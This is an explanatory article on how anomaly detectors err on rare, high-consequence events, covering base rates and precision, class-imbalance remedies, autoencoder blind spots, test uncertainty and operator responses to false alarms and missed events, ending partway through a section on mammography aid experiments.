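# Errors of AI anomaly detectors on rare, high-consequence events and their effect on operators

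## Rare events, alerts and the two kinds of error

An anomaly detector is a computer system that scores how unusual a case is, or how likely it is to be a harmful event, and raises an alert when the score passes a set level. Factories use these systems on machine readings, companies on login records, clinics on X-ray images, airports on luggage scans and schools on camera footage. The events they look for are rare but have serious consequences. *A comprehensive survey on rare event prediction* (AIhub, 2023) gives a mild example from paper mills, where breaks in the paper make up under 1% of cases but can cost $10,000 an hour. An intruder in a bank's network or a gun in a school corridor is even rarer and much more serious.

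The detector sends alerts to an operator, such as a plant controller, security analyst, baggage screener or school official, who decides what to do about them. Both the detector and the operator can commit a miss, by treating a real event as harmless, or a false alarm, by seeing danger where there is none. The detector's errors also change how often the operator errs.

### From score to alert

A detector's model first gives every case a score. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, describe one common method for login records, the isolation forest, which needs no past examples of attacks. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. An unusual login ends up alone after a few splits and scores near 1, while an ordinary one takes many splits and scores well below 0.5.

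A threshold then turns the scores into alerts. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the example of a fixed rule, such as the average score plus some number of standard deviations. Ghantasala and colleagues instead base the threshold on how many alerts the security team can review in a day. If the team can handle 50 and the system scores 100,000 logins, the threshold is set so that only the top 0.05% of recent scores exceed it. The number of alerts then depends on staffing rather than the number of attacks, so the team still receives about 50 alerts on a day with no attack, all of them false.

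Three rates describe the results. The hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real events that raise an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are real events. The detector and its threshold determine the hit rate and false-alarm rate, but precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real events.

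### Ten real events in a million cases

Suppose a hypothetical detector checks 1,000,000 cases, of which 10 are real events. With a hit rate of 90%, it finds 9 of the 10. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms from the 999,990 harmless cases. The operator receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. Precision is therefore about 0.9%, or one real event in every 112 alerts.

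Overall accuracy, the share of all cases the detector classifies correctly, is 99.9%. A detector that never raised an alert would be more accurate, at 99.999%. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) make the same point in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* with a base rate of 1%, where a model that always predicts "no event" is 99% accurate. They name precision as the measure that reveals this failure. The hit rate reveals it more directly, because a model that never alerts has a hit rate of zero, while its precision is undefined.

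Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table uses the same million cases and adds invented results for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Events found | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | about 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| As in the example | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| High | 6 | 4 | about 100 | 5.7% | 99.99% |
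| No alerts at all | 0 | 10 | 0 | none | 99.999% |

Accuracy rises with each row down the table, but so does the number of missed events. Even at the high setting, 94% of alerts are false. For half the alerts to be real while the detector still found 9 events, it could raise only 9 false alarms, a false-alarm rate about 110 times lower than the example's.

Bulgakov and Turchin give the general relation. With base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

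precision = (p × H) / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

As the base rate p shrinks, the numerator of precision shrinks with it, while the false-alarm term in the denominator hardly changes. Precision therefore falls towards zero unless the false-alarm rate falls about as fast as the base rate. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies this reasoning to cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate would produce mostly false alarms.

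Designers of safety equipment usually accept the false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach", in which the alarm sounds at the slightest deviation so that few critical events escape. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) that designers of naval software that looks for underwater mines in sonar images also tune it to flag too much, for fear of missing a mine. Factories have a reason to flag less. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026) presents a case study of transmission testing at Ford. Engineers could investigate every unit that looked odd in any of five test phases, but this cautious policy would produce a large number of false positives, so the method also ranks units by how far they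 exceed the limits.

Acting on alerts can be worthwhile even when precision is low. In Bulgakov and Turchin's cost model, it is worthwhile as long as one response costs less than the precision multiplied by the cost of the event and by the chance that the response prevents it. With the example detector's precision of 0.9%, a paper break that costs $10,000 and a response that always works, each alert justifies spending up to about $89. That covers a quick look at a gauge but probably not stopping the production line. The calculation assumes that operators respond to alerts in the same way however many they have already seen.

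### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting on an alert, as when a controller goes to inspect a pump after the alarm sounds. Reliance is treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, as when the controller gets on with other work because no alarm has sounded.

According to *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, compliance should in principle depend on precision, and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of cases without an alert that really are harmless. False alarms lower precision, so they mainly threaten compliance, while misses lower the negative predictive value and mainly threaten reliance.

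When events are rare, a detector's silence can be right almost every time even if it misses some of the events. The detector in the million-case example misses one real event in ten, but only one of its 998,991 silences is wrong, so silence is right 99.9999% of the time. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators learn from experience how often alerts and silences turn out to be right, rather than the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. An operator of the example detector would learn to doubt alerts and trust silence, and on most days both habits would work.

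Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of precision on 56 students running a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system judged whether containers were faulty, and the students decided whether to send each one for rework while also doing mental arithmetic. In every group, the alarm system had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The groups differed only in the base rate of faulty containers, which ranged from roughly 5% to roughly 82% and moved precision from 0.1 to 0.9. In the second half of the session, the students acted on about 16% of alarms at a precision of 0.1 and on almost all of them at 0.7 and above. Of the 35 students who worked at a precision of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. This is an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms weaken the response to later ones.

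Under the pay scheme, students earned more by ignoring the alarms, which were mostly false, because a wrong decision lost them two points whether it let a faulty container through or sent a good one back. In a real plant, a missed fault may cost thousands of times more than an unnecessary check. The students also had no way to verify an alarm. In a second experiment, where students could check alarms against other data, they left far fewer unanswered.

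False alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance, so the pairing of false alarms with compliance and misses with reliance holds only in part. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group's aid raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures. Another group's aid missed 32 of 40 failures but raised no false alarms. Students answered the miss-prone aid's alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to answer even its true alerts. They also tracked the target worse while the aid was silent, a sign that they no longer trusted its silence, even though it never missed a failure.

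Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with cues that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit. In two of the groups, the "no threat" cue was right 90% of the time, but students relied on it only in the group whose "threat" cue was right 95% of the time, not in the group whose "threat" cue was right 75% of the time. Changing how often the "no threat" cue was right had no measurable effect on compliance with the "threat" cue.

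In both experiments, half the trials contained a target and students learned after each trial whether they had been right, so misses were frequent and visible. An operator who waits years for a real event gets little such feedback, and may keep relying on a poor detector because nobody sees it fail.

### Misses by detector and operator together

Whether an aid makes people safer depends on how many real events get past both detector and operator. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out a way to calculate this for readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) who use software that marks suspicious areas. In simpler notation:

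joint miss rate = m × h(silent) + (1 − m) × h(alert)

Here m is the detector's miss rate, h(silent) is the operator's miss rate on real events that raise no alert, and h(alert) is the operator's miss rate on real events that raise one.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that there are 1,000 real events, m is 10%, h(silent) is 60% and h(alert) is 5%. The detector stays silent on 100 events, and the operator misses 60 of them. It raises an alert on the other 900, and the operator wrongly dismisses 45. The total is 105 missed events, or 10.5%. If an operator with no aid would miss 20%, or 200 events, the aid nearly halves the misses. The true unaided figure depends on the base rate, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

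If the detector's silence did not influence the operator, h(silent) would stay at 20% and the joint miss rate would be 6.5% instead of 10.5%. Trust in that silence therefore leads to 40 more missed events in every thousand. Comparing the totals, 20% without the aid and 10.5% with it, would not reveal this loss, because an aid can reduce misses overall while making operators less likely to catch the events it misses.

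Multiplying the operator's miss rate by the detector's is a common shortcut that leaves out this effect completely. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses it to calculate that a person who overlooks 20% of hazards and an AI that overlooks 30% together overlook 6%. The same method would give 2% for the illustration above, compared with 10.5% from the full formula. It assumes that the operator acts on every true alert and is as vigilant when the detector is silent as when working alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) ties this kind of independence to an idealized setting in which neither party has access to the other's output, whereas an operator's job is to read the detector's output. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) examined decisions about cancers that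 computer-aided detection (CAD) software had left unmarked. Readers using the software recalled the patient for further tests in 21% of decisions, compared with 46% for other readers who saw the same cases without it.

The comparison on the same cases matters because events that are hard for software may be hard for people too, so a high h(silent) does not prove that the detector misled anyone. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical mix of 90% easy cancers and 10% difficult ones. On easy cancers, the reader misses 18% when the software fails and 14% when it succeeds, so its output makes little difference. On difficult ones, the figures are 90% and 40%. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cancers lowers the joint miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same cut on the difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. Improving the detector alone cannot bring the joint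 miss rate below h(alert), the share of events that the operator dismisses despite a correct alert.

The formula also shows how an aid can do net harm. If m rises from 10% to 30% in the illustration, the joint miss rate becomes 21.5%, slightly worse than with no aid. If the threshold is instead lowered until m is only 2%, but many false alarms lead the operator to dismiss 25% of true alerts, the joint miss rate is 25.7%. To rule out the first outcome, a buyer would need to know m, which is hard to measure when events are rare. Detectors trained on few real events tend to miss them, and test data also contain few real events. With ten in the test set, a single event changes the measured miss rate by ten percentage points.

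## How skewed training data produces misses and false alarms

Engineers build anomaly detectors in two main ways. They can train a classifier on labelled examples of harmful events and harmless cases, or train a model on normal data alone and raise an alert when a new case does not fit the model. Classifiers suffer from class imbalance because harmless cases far outnumber harmful events in the training data. Models of normal data need no recorded events, but they detect unusual cases, which are not always harmful.

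### Why a classifier rarely predicts a rare event

Training adjusts a classifier to lower its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. If one of 10,000 training cases is an event, the other 9,999 dominate that average. A change to the model that lowers the loss on each harmless case by 0.001 but raises the loss on the event by 5 still lowers the total loss by about 5. The change therefore counts as an improvement, even though the classifier does much worse on the only event.

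A classifier also learns the base rate, and this affects its decisions even when its probabilities are exactly right. With base rate p, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of an event = p / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the observed readings are among events as among harmless cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds of an event start at 1 to 9,999, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 9,999 for the probability to pass a threshold of 0.5. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 would give a probability of only 9%, and no alert. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) notes that mainstream software libraries use 0.5 by default, and that almost none of the credit-card fraud studies it reviews report their threshold.

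A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm cost the same. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 times as much. An alert is then worthwhile when the probability q of an event satisfies:

1,000 × q > 1 − q

The right threshold is therefore 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the likelihood ratio needed falls from 9,999 to about 10.

A hypothetical sensor shows how much this matters. Its readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in harmless cases and on 3 during events. The table gives the results for a million cases, 100 of them events, with a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and 1,000 for each miss. The last row is for a classifier trained on equal numbers of events and harmless cases, then used at the true base rate.

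| Training data and threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Events found | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural data, 0.5 | 9,999 | 6 | 2 | about 94,200 |
| Natural data, 1/1,001 | 10 | 77 | about 11,700 | about 34,900 |
| Balanced data, 0.5 | 1 | 93 | about 66,800 | about 73,500 |

Every row uses the same sensor. With the default threshold, the classifier misses 94 of the 100 events because it requires too much evidence. Balancing the data removes most of the misses but has the same effect as counting each miss as 9,999 false alarms, about ten times its actual cost in this example. The cost-based threshold has the lowest total cost of the three, but over 99% of its alerts are false.

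### What no threshold can repair

Moving the threshold changes how many cases raise an alert but not how the classifier ranks them. If an event scores lower than 50,000 harmless cases, any threshold low enough to catch it also raises 50,000 false alarms.

A detector can rank cases poorly because events and harmless cases produce overlapping readings. Suppose the sensor's average reading rises by only half a standard deviation during an event, instead of three. A likelihood ratio of 10 then requires a reading almost 5 standard deviations above the harmless average, which only about one event in 150,000 would reach. To find half the events, the detector would have to raise an alert on 31% of harmless cases. Only better sensors, or more readings of each case, would help.

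A shortage of examples is another cause. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remedies for class imbalance, lists it among the difficulties researchers find in imbalanced data, along with noise and "small disjuncts", which are varieties of event with few examples each. Twenty recorded pump failures might include twelve worn bearings, seven leaks and one cracked shaft. A classifier cannot learn from one cracked shaft which readings are typical of cracks and which were particular to that pump on that day. If a future pump fails in a way none of the twenty did, its readings may resemble normal operation more than they resemble any known failure.

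Wrong labels do more damage when events are rare. AIhub lists measurement errors and subjective decisions among the reasons events are scarce in datasets. If a dataset of a million cases contains 100 real events, and staff wrongly label one in 10,000 harmless cases as an event, they add about 100 false events, and about half of the event labels are wrong. The same error rate would hardly matter in a balanced dataset. Annotators also overlook rare events, and the detector is then trained to treat each of those events as harmless.

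### Detectors trained only on normal data

When engineers have no usable record of events, they often train an autoencoder on normal data. This neural network compresses each case into fewer numbers, then uses them to approximate the original values. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed values. Engineers assume that a network trained only on normal cases will reconstruct abnormal ones badly.

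If a machine has two sensors whose scaled readings are always equal in normal operation, an autoencoder can compress each pair of readings into its average and rebuild both readings from that average. It rebuilds a normal pair (3, 3) as (3, 3), with an error of 0. It rebuilds a faulty pair (3, 1) as (2, 2), with an error of 1 in each reading, so the detector can flag it.

The threshold also comes from normal data. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (Chen and Jiang, 2025) describes the usual steps for industrial plants. Engineers calculate the error for each normal training sample, estimate how these errors are distributed, and set the threshold at a high quantile, which is 99% in the paper's experiments. Any new sample above the threshold triggers an alarm. By design, about 1% of normal samples exceed it, so a plant that takes a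 sample every three minutes would get about five false alarms a day. With 500 normal training samples, only five lie in the top 1%, so the estimated threshold can be rough. No step uses data from real faults, so the procedure sets the false-alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown.

#### Anomalies that the model reconstructs well

The autoencoder in the two-sensor example would also rebuild the pair (50, 50) perfectly, although no normal reading was near 50. It has learned that the readings are equal, but not how large they can be. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder has zero error on some points arbitrarily far from the training data. In experiments, they found similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders, both beyond the normal data and in the gaps between its clusters.

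Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched for images that it would wrongly accept as normal. One artificial image resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. No threshold could flag that image without also flagging every training image. The search did not measure how often real faults fall into such blind spots. The blind spots did not appear in every network, and in some networks they disappeared and returned between rounds of training. Bouman and Heskes conclude that engineers who have only normal data cannot accurately judge whether a network will fail on future cases.

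*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) attributes these misses to models learning too broad a range of patterns. It also identifies the opposite failure, in which a model loses patterns that occur in only one part of the normal data. Such a model would reconstruct those normal cases poorly and raise false alarms on them.

#### Rare but harmless states

Operators also put machines into unusual states on purpose. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, labelled years of readings from real spacecraft with help from the engineers who operate them. In one mission they marked 31 anomalies and 613 "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. A detector that flagged all of these events and nothing else would have a precision of about 5%.

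The readings alone may not distinguish anomalies from rare nominal events. A reset is harmless if operators commanded it and an anomaly if they didn't, so a detector would need the command log to tell which it was. None of the algorithms in the benchmark could explicitly make this distinction. On a small set of channels from this mission, a version of the isolation forest scored 0.949 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and hit rate, but that measure counted rare nominal events as correct detections. No algorithm accurately identified the nine real anomalies in the mission's full test data.

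#### Slow and faint faults

A fault that changes the readings less than ordinary noise usually stays under the threshold. Researchers often study this with the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables and 21 kinds of fault. Chen and Jiang compared eight monitoring methods on it. All eight detected the loss of a feed in more than 99% of faulty samples. The best detection rates were 8.0% and 5.8% for two small disturbances in the temperature of another feed, and 14.8% for a sticking cooling-water valve. The method that reached 5.8% also raised alarms on 8.8% of the normal samples before the fault began, so its alarms were not useful for detecting that fault.

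Autoencoders do no better on the valve fault. In *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection*, a 2021 comparison of four methods, an autoencoder missed 96.4% of the faulty samples at a false-alarm rate of 0.63%. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) leaves out these three faults, citing earlier findings that they cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data.

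A detector with a poor model of normal operation can also miss faint faults that it would detect with another model. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) simulated unusually weak faults in the same plant. Monitoring based on principal component analysis, which assumes linear relationships between variables, detected none of them, but methods that allowed for curved relationships did detect faults.

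Combining many readings can expose a small but lasting change. If the invented sensor shifts by half a standard deviation and its readings are independent, the average of 36 readings separates faults from normal operation as clearly as a single reading separates events in the table above. At one reading every three minutes, collecting them takes almost two hours. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) similarly reports that a method that adds up deviations over time can detect the three faint Tennessee Eastman faults, but only a relatively long time after they begin.

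### Reweighting, resampling and synthetic examples

When engineers have labelled events, they can try to offset the imbalance during training by reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each event by a chosen factor. For an ideal classifier, a weight of 1,000 with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same alerts as no weighting with a threshold of 1/1,001. Reweighting corrects the classifier's tendency to require too much evidence before alerting, but it adds no information about events.

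Resampling changes the training set itself. Undersampling discards harmless cases until the two groups are closer in size, which speeds up training but may remove useful examples of normal variation. Oversampling repeats the recorded events, and the classifier may then memorise their accidental details. SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates artificial events instead. It picks a recorded event, picks one of its five nearest neighbours among the other events, and places a new point at random on the line between them:

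new event = event A + r × (event B − event A), with r between 0 and 1

A method that creates artificial failures between known ones could use two pump failures with readings (2, 6) and (4, 10) to produce a third at (3, 8). It cannot produce kinds of failure that lie outside the known events. If harmless cases lie between the two failures, the new point is wrongly labeled a failure. Intharah and colleagues cite a research group that hid some harmless cases, ran such methods on the rest, and found that the artificial events often lay closer to the hidden harmless cases than to real events.

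Generative models, which learn the overall pattern of the events and use it to create new ones, can produce more realistic examples. According to *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026), the models typically need more computing power and larger training sets, and these applications lack large sets of events.

#### The price in calibration

All these methods can distort the classifier's probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 10%, about 10% turn out to be events. One trained on a balanced set gives probabilities that would be right if half of all cases were events. If only 1 in 10,000 cases is an event, aPredicted probability of 99% from this classifier corresponds to a true probability of about 1%. An operator who reads "99%" would greatly overestimate the chance of an event, and a cost-based threshold of 1/1,001 applied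 to such scores would raise far too many alerts.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured this distortion as the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, using two kinds of classifier on five public datasets. The gap was 0.052 with no correction, 0.058 with reweighting, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most skewed dataset, with 70 harmless cases per event, undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395.

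Liu attributes that last result mainly to the size of the training set, which undersampling had reduced to about 50 cases, because another random sample of 50 gave almost the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a small training set from the effect of an unrealistic base rate. The dataset also contained only 34 events in total.

If undersampling has changed only the base rate, engineers can undo the distortion by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the true starting odds to the artificial ones. Liu found that this does not work for SMOTE, which also changes what events look like. Recalibration, which fits a correction to data held back from training, cut SMOTE's error from 0.061 to 0.021. However, Liu's method set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration, which is a drawback when events are scarce. In simulations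 reviewed by Intharah and colleagues, Carriero and colleagues (2025) found that recalibration could not always correct the distortion.

### Recent comparisons of the remedies

In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained medical prediction models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. They compared the original data with three balanced versions, made by undersampling, duplicating events and SMOTE. None generally improved ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The median changes were between −0.002 and −0.01. The probabilities became less accurate, with the Brier score, their average squared error, rising by 0.029 to 0.080. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left ROC-AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184.

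The one clear gain came in predicting dangerously low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But it lowered PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all hit rates, from 0.22 to 0.19. Operators would therefore probably have received more false alarms for the same number of detected events, at least at some hit rates.

Intharah and colleagues' benchmark helps explain why so many studies nevertheless report success. Across 636 combinations of dataset and classifier, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of cases by G-mean, 49.7% by ROC-AUC and only 34.3% by PR-AUC. G-mean is the square root of the hit rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that raise no alert. It doesn't account for precision, so almost any shift towards more alerts raises it. In the sensor table, the balanced classifier has a higher G-mean than the cost-based threshold (0.93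 against 0.87) but costs twice as much. With two strong classifiers, random forests and gradient boosting, a tuned threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even by G-mean, by about 0.04.

Musayev's results are more favourable to resampling. Across 45 tasks, SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1, which combines precision and hit rate, by an average of 0.076. But tuning the threshold alone raised it by 0.059, and the median gain was 0.026 for both. The benefit of SMOTE also depended on the classifier, and was 0.170 for a neural network but 0.005 for logistic regression. Thirty of the 45 tasks used artificial data, and the other 15 came from only three sources.

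Musayev also tested the methods on 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A random forest scored 0.861 without correction and 0.838 with SMOTE and a tuned threshold. The same treatment raised gradient boosting, which had performed badly on the raw data, from 0.589 to 0.842, but this was still below the best untreated classifier.

In the fraud data, the random forest could find 82% of the frauds at a precision of at least 90%, while an autoencoder trained only on legitimate transactions could find 14%. Labelled events are clearly valuable when there are hundreds of them. However, the test favoured the random forest because Musayev split the transactions at random instead of by date. The test frauds therefore came from the same period as the training frauds, which made the test easier than one with a new type of fraud.

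Liu and Luo compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets and found that no single method was best on all of them. For classifiers on tabular data, the evidence favours starting with a strong model, the natural base rate and a threshold that reflects how serious misses and false alarms are, and adopting resampling only if it beats that combination. There is less evidence for images. Intharah and colleagues describe work in which image classifiers learned visual features at least as well from the natural data as from balanced data, and only the final decision step benefited from balancing.

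The data in these experiments was mostly less imbalanced than what many real detectors face. Events made up at least 1.8% of cases in the medical datasets and about 0.17% in the fraud data, compared with 0.01% in the 1-in-10,000 example. Musayev found that threshold tuning helped most when there were 15 to 40 harmless cases per event and helped less when there were more than 100. The benefit probably shrank because the data used to choose the threshold contained too few events, though the study did not test this directly.

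### How few events make test results uncertain

Suppose a detector finds 18 of 20 events in a test, a hit rate of 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, is:

(h + z²/2n ± z × √(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here h is the measured hit rate, n is the number of events, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With h = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be 3% or 30%. In the earlier illustration of joint miss rates, raising the detector's miss rate from 10% to 30% made a helpful aid slightly harmful. Twenty events are too few to distinguish those two rates.

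Even if the detector found all 20 events, the interval would include miss rates of up to 16%. A second detector that found 16 of 20 would have an interval of about 58% to 92%, which overlaps widely with the interval for the detector that found 18. Finding 180 of 200 events would narrow the interval to between 85% and 93%, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 200 events takes about two million cases.

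Harmless cases are plentiful, so the same test measures the false alarm rate much more precisely. The 200,000 cases needed to collect 20 events might produce 200 false alarms, a rate of 0.1%, with an interval of roughly 0.09% to 0.11%. A buyer can therefore know quite accurately how often a detector will interrupt its operators but have little idea how many events it will miss.

The Wilson interval also assumes that the events are independent and typical of future ones. Twenty faults from two machines provide less evidence than one fault from each of twenty machines. Kotowski and colleagues add that most public test sets for detectors that monitor readings over time have flaws that prevent a fair comparison.

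Resampling can make test results look better than they are. If engineers create artificial events before they set aside the test data, some of those events will blend training and test cases, so the classifier will train on near-copies of the cases used to test it. Intharah and colleagues found this mistake in 46 of the 110 studies they read that applied resampling to practical problems. They also cite a review of research on premature birth, in which more than 20 studies had near-perfect scores that fell sharply when the reviewers set aside the test data before resampling.

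In 46 of the 110 studies, the test data themselves had an artificial share of events. This inflates precision even if the classifier is unchanged. On a balanced test set, the detector in the earlier million-case example would have a precision of 99.9% instead of 0.9%.

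## Experiments on searching mammograms with a fallible aid

In a clinic, a missed cancer usually stays hidden until it causes symptoms or appears on a later scan, so nobody can count a reader's misses at the time. Psychologists avoid this problem by pasting pictures of cancers onto healthy mammograms. They know where every cancer is, and can control how rare the cancers are and how often a computer aid marks the right spot. Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has run a series of these experiments with several co-authors. The results depend partly on how people search for rare targets without an aid.

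### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. According to Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people in their study missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when only 1% did. Professionals also miss rare targets. When Evans and colleagues added known cancers to a clinic's routine reading, trained readers missed 30% of them.

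Searchers are more likely to miss targets that are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Cancer has many visible signs, and any one of them may be ten times rarer than cancer.

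Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they give up searching sooner and demand more evidence before calling something a target. Eye-tracking supports the first cause. Rich and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look directly at the target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that more than a third of radiologists' misses happen because they never looked at the area around the cancer. Some researchers also blamed the habit of pressing the "no" key, but this explains only part of the effect, since people still miss more targets when targets are rare even if they can correct their last answer.

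Researchers measure the second cause with signal detection theory. It separates sensitivity (d′), which is how well people can tell targets from harmless images, from the criterion (c), which is how much evidence they need before they report a target:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

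Raising the criterion for rare targets makes sense if misses and false alarms are equally bad. To be right as often as possible, an observer with a d′ of 3, like the invented sensor used earlier, would raise c from 0 at a base rate of 50% to 0.73 at 10% and 1.53 at 1%. This observer would miss 7%, 22% and 51% of targets, respectively. The people in the 2005 study missed a smaller share of targets at the two lower base rates. Their reluctance to report targets is a problem mainly because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary check.

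*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half the trials contained one, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

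The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and people come to expect no target. Many operators get little or no immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that the effect may be smaller in real work than in experiments with constant feedback.

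Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed searches by 60 people, who each looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. Targets appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the statistical model that best predicted their misses included mind wandering but not how often targets appeared.

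The title goes further than this evidence. The best model also included no effect of the base rate on mind wandering, so it links misses to inattention but not inattention to rarity. On displays without a target, which made up 90% of the low-prevalence group's work, the two groups did not clearly differ in how often their minds wandered. Mind wandering also slowed people down on those displays, whereas rare targets sped them up, so mind wandering cannot explain why people stop early when targets are rare. Dewis and colleagues themselves conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

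Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tried to lower people's criterion for reporting a cancer. After each block of mammograms, they told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These figures were invented. The participants missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Other participants, who received invented figures for both misses and false alarms, missed no fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses.

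### Marks that are right, misplaced or missing

A computer aid could counter the low-prevalence effect by pointing to the target. Kunar's 2022 study tested this in two experiments, each with 20 participants who had no training in reading mammograms. Every participant searched 1,000 images in each of two conditions, and 10% of the images contained a cancer. The aid drew a red box on some of them:

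| Images | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cancer | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Without a cancer | none | 225 | 675 | 900 |

Only 60 of the 305 boxes (20%) marked a cancer. The absence of a box was more informative, since only 20 of the 695 images without one (2.9%) contained a cancer, compared with 10% of all images. Participants therefore had some reason to demand more evidence on unmarked images, and even a sensible observer would miss more cancers there. This reasoning does not apply to misplaced boxes, because 26% of the images with a box had a cancer somewhere, so any box was a good reason to search the whole image more carefully.

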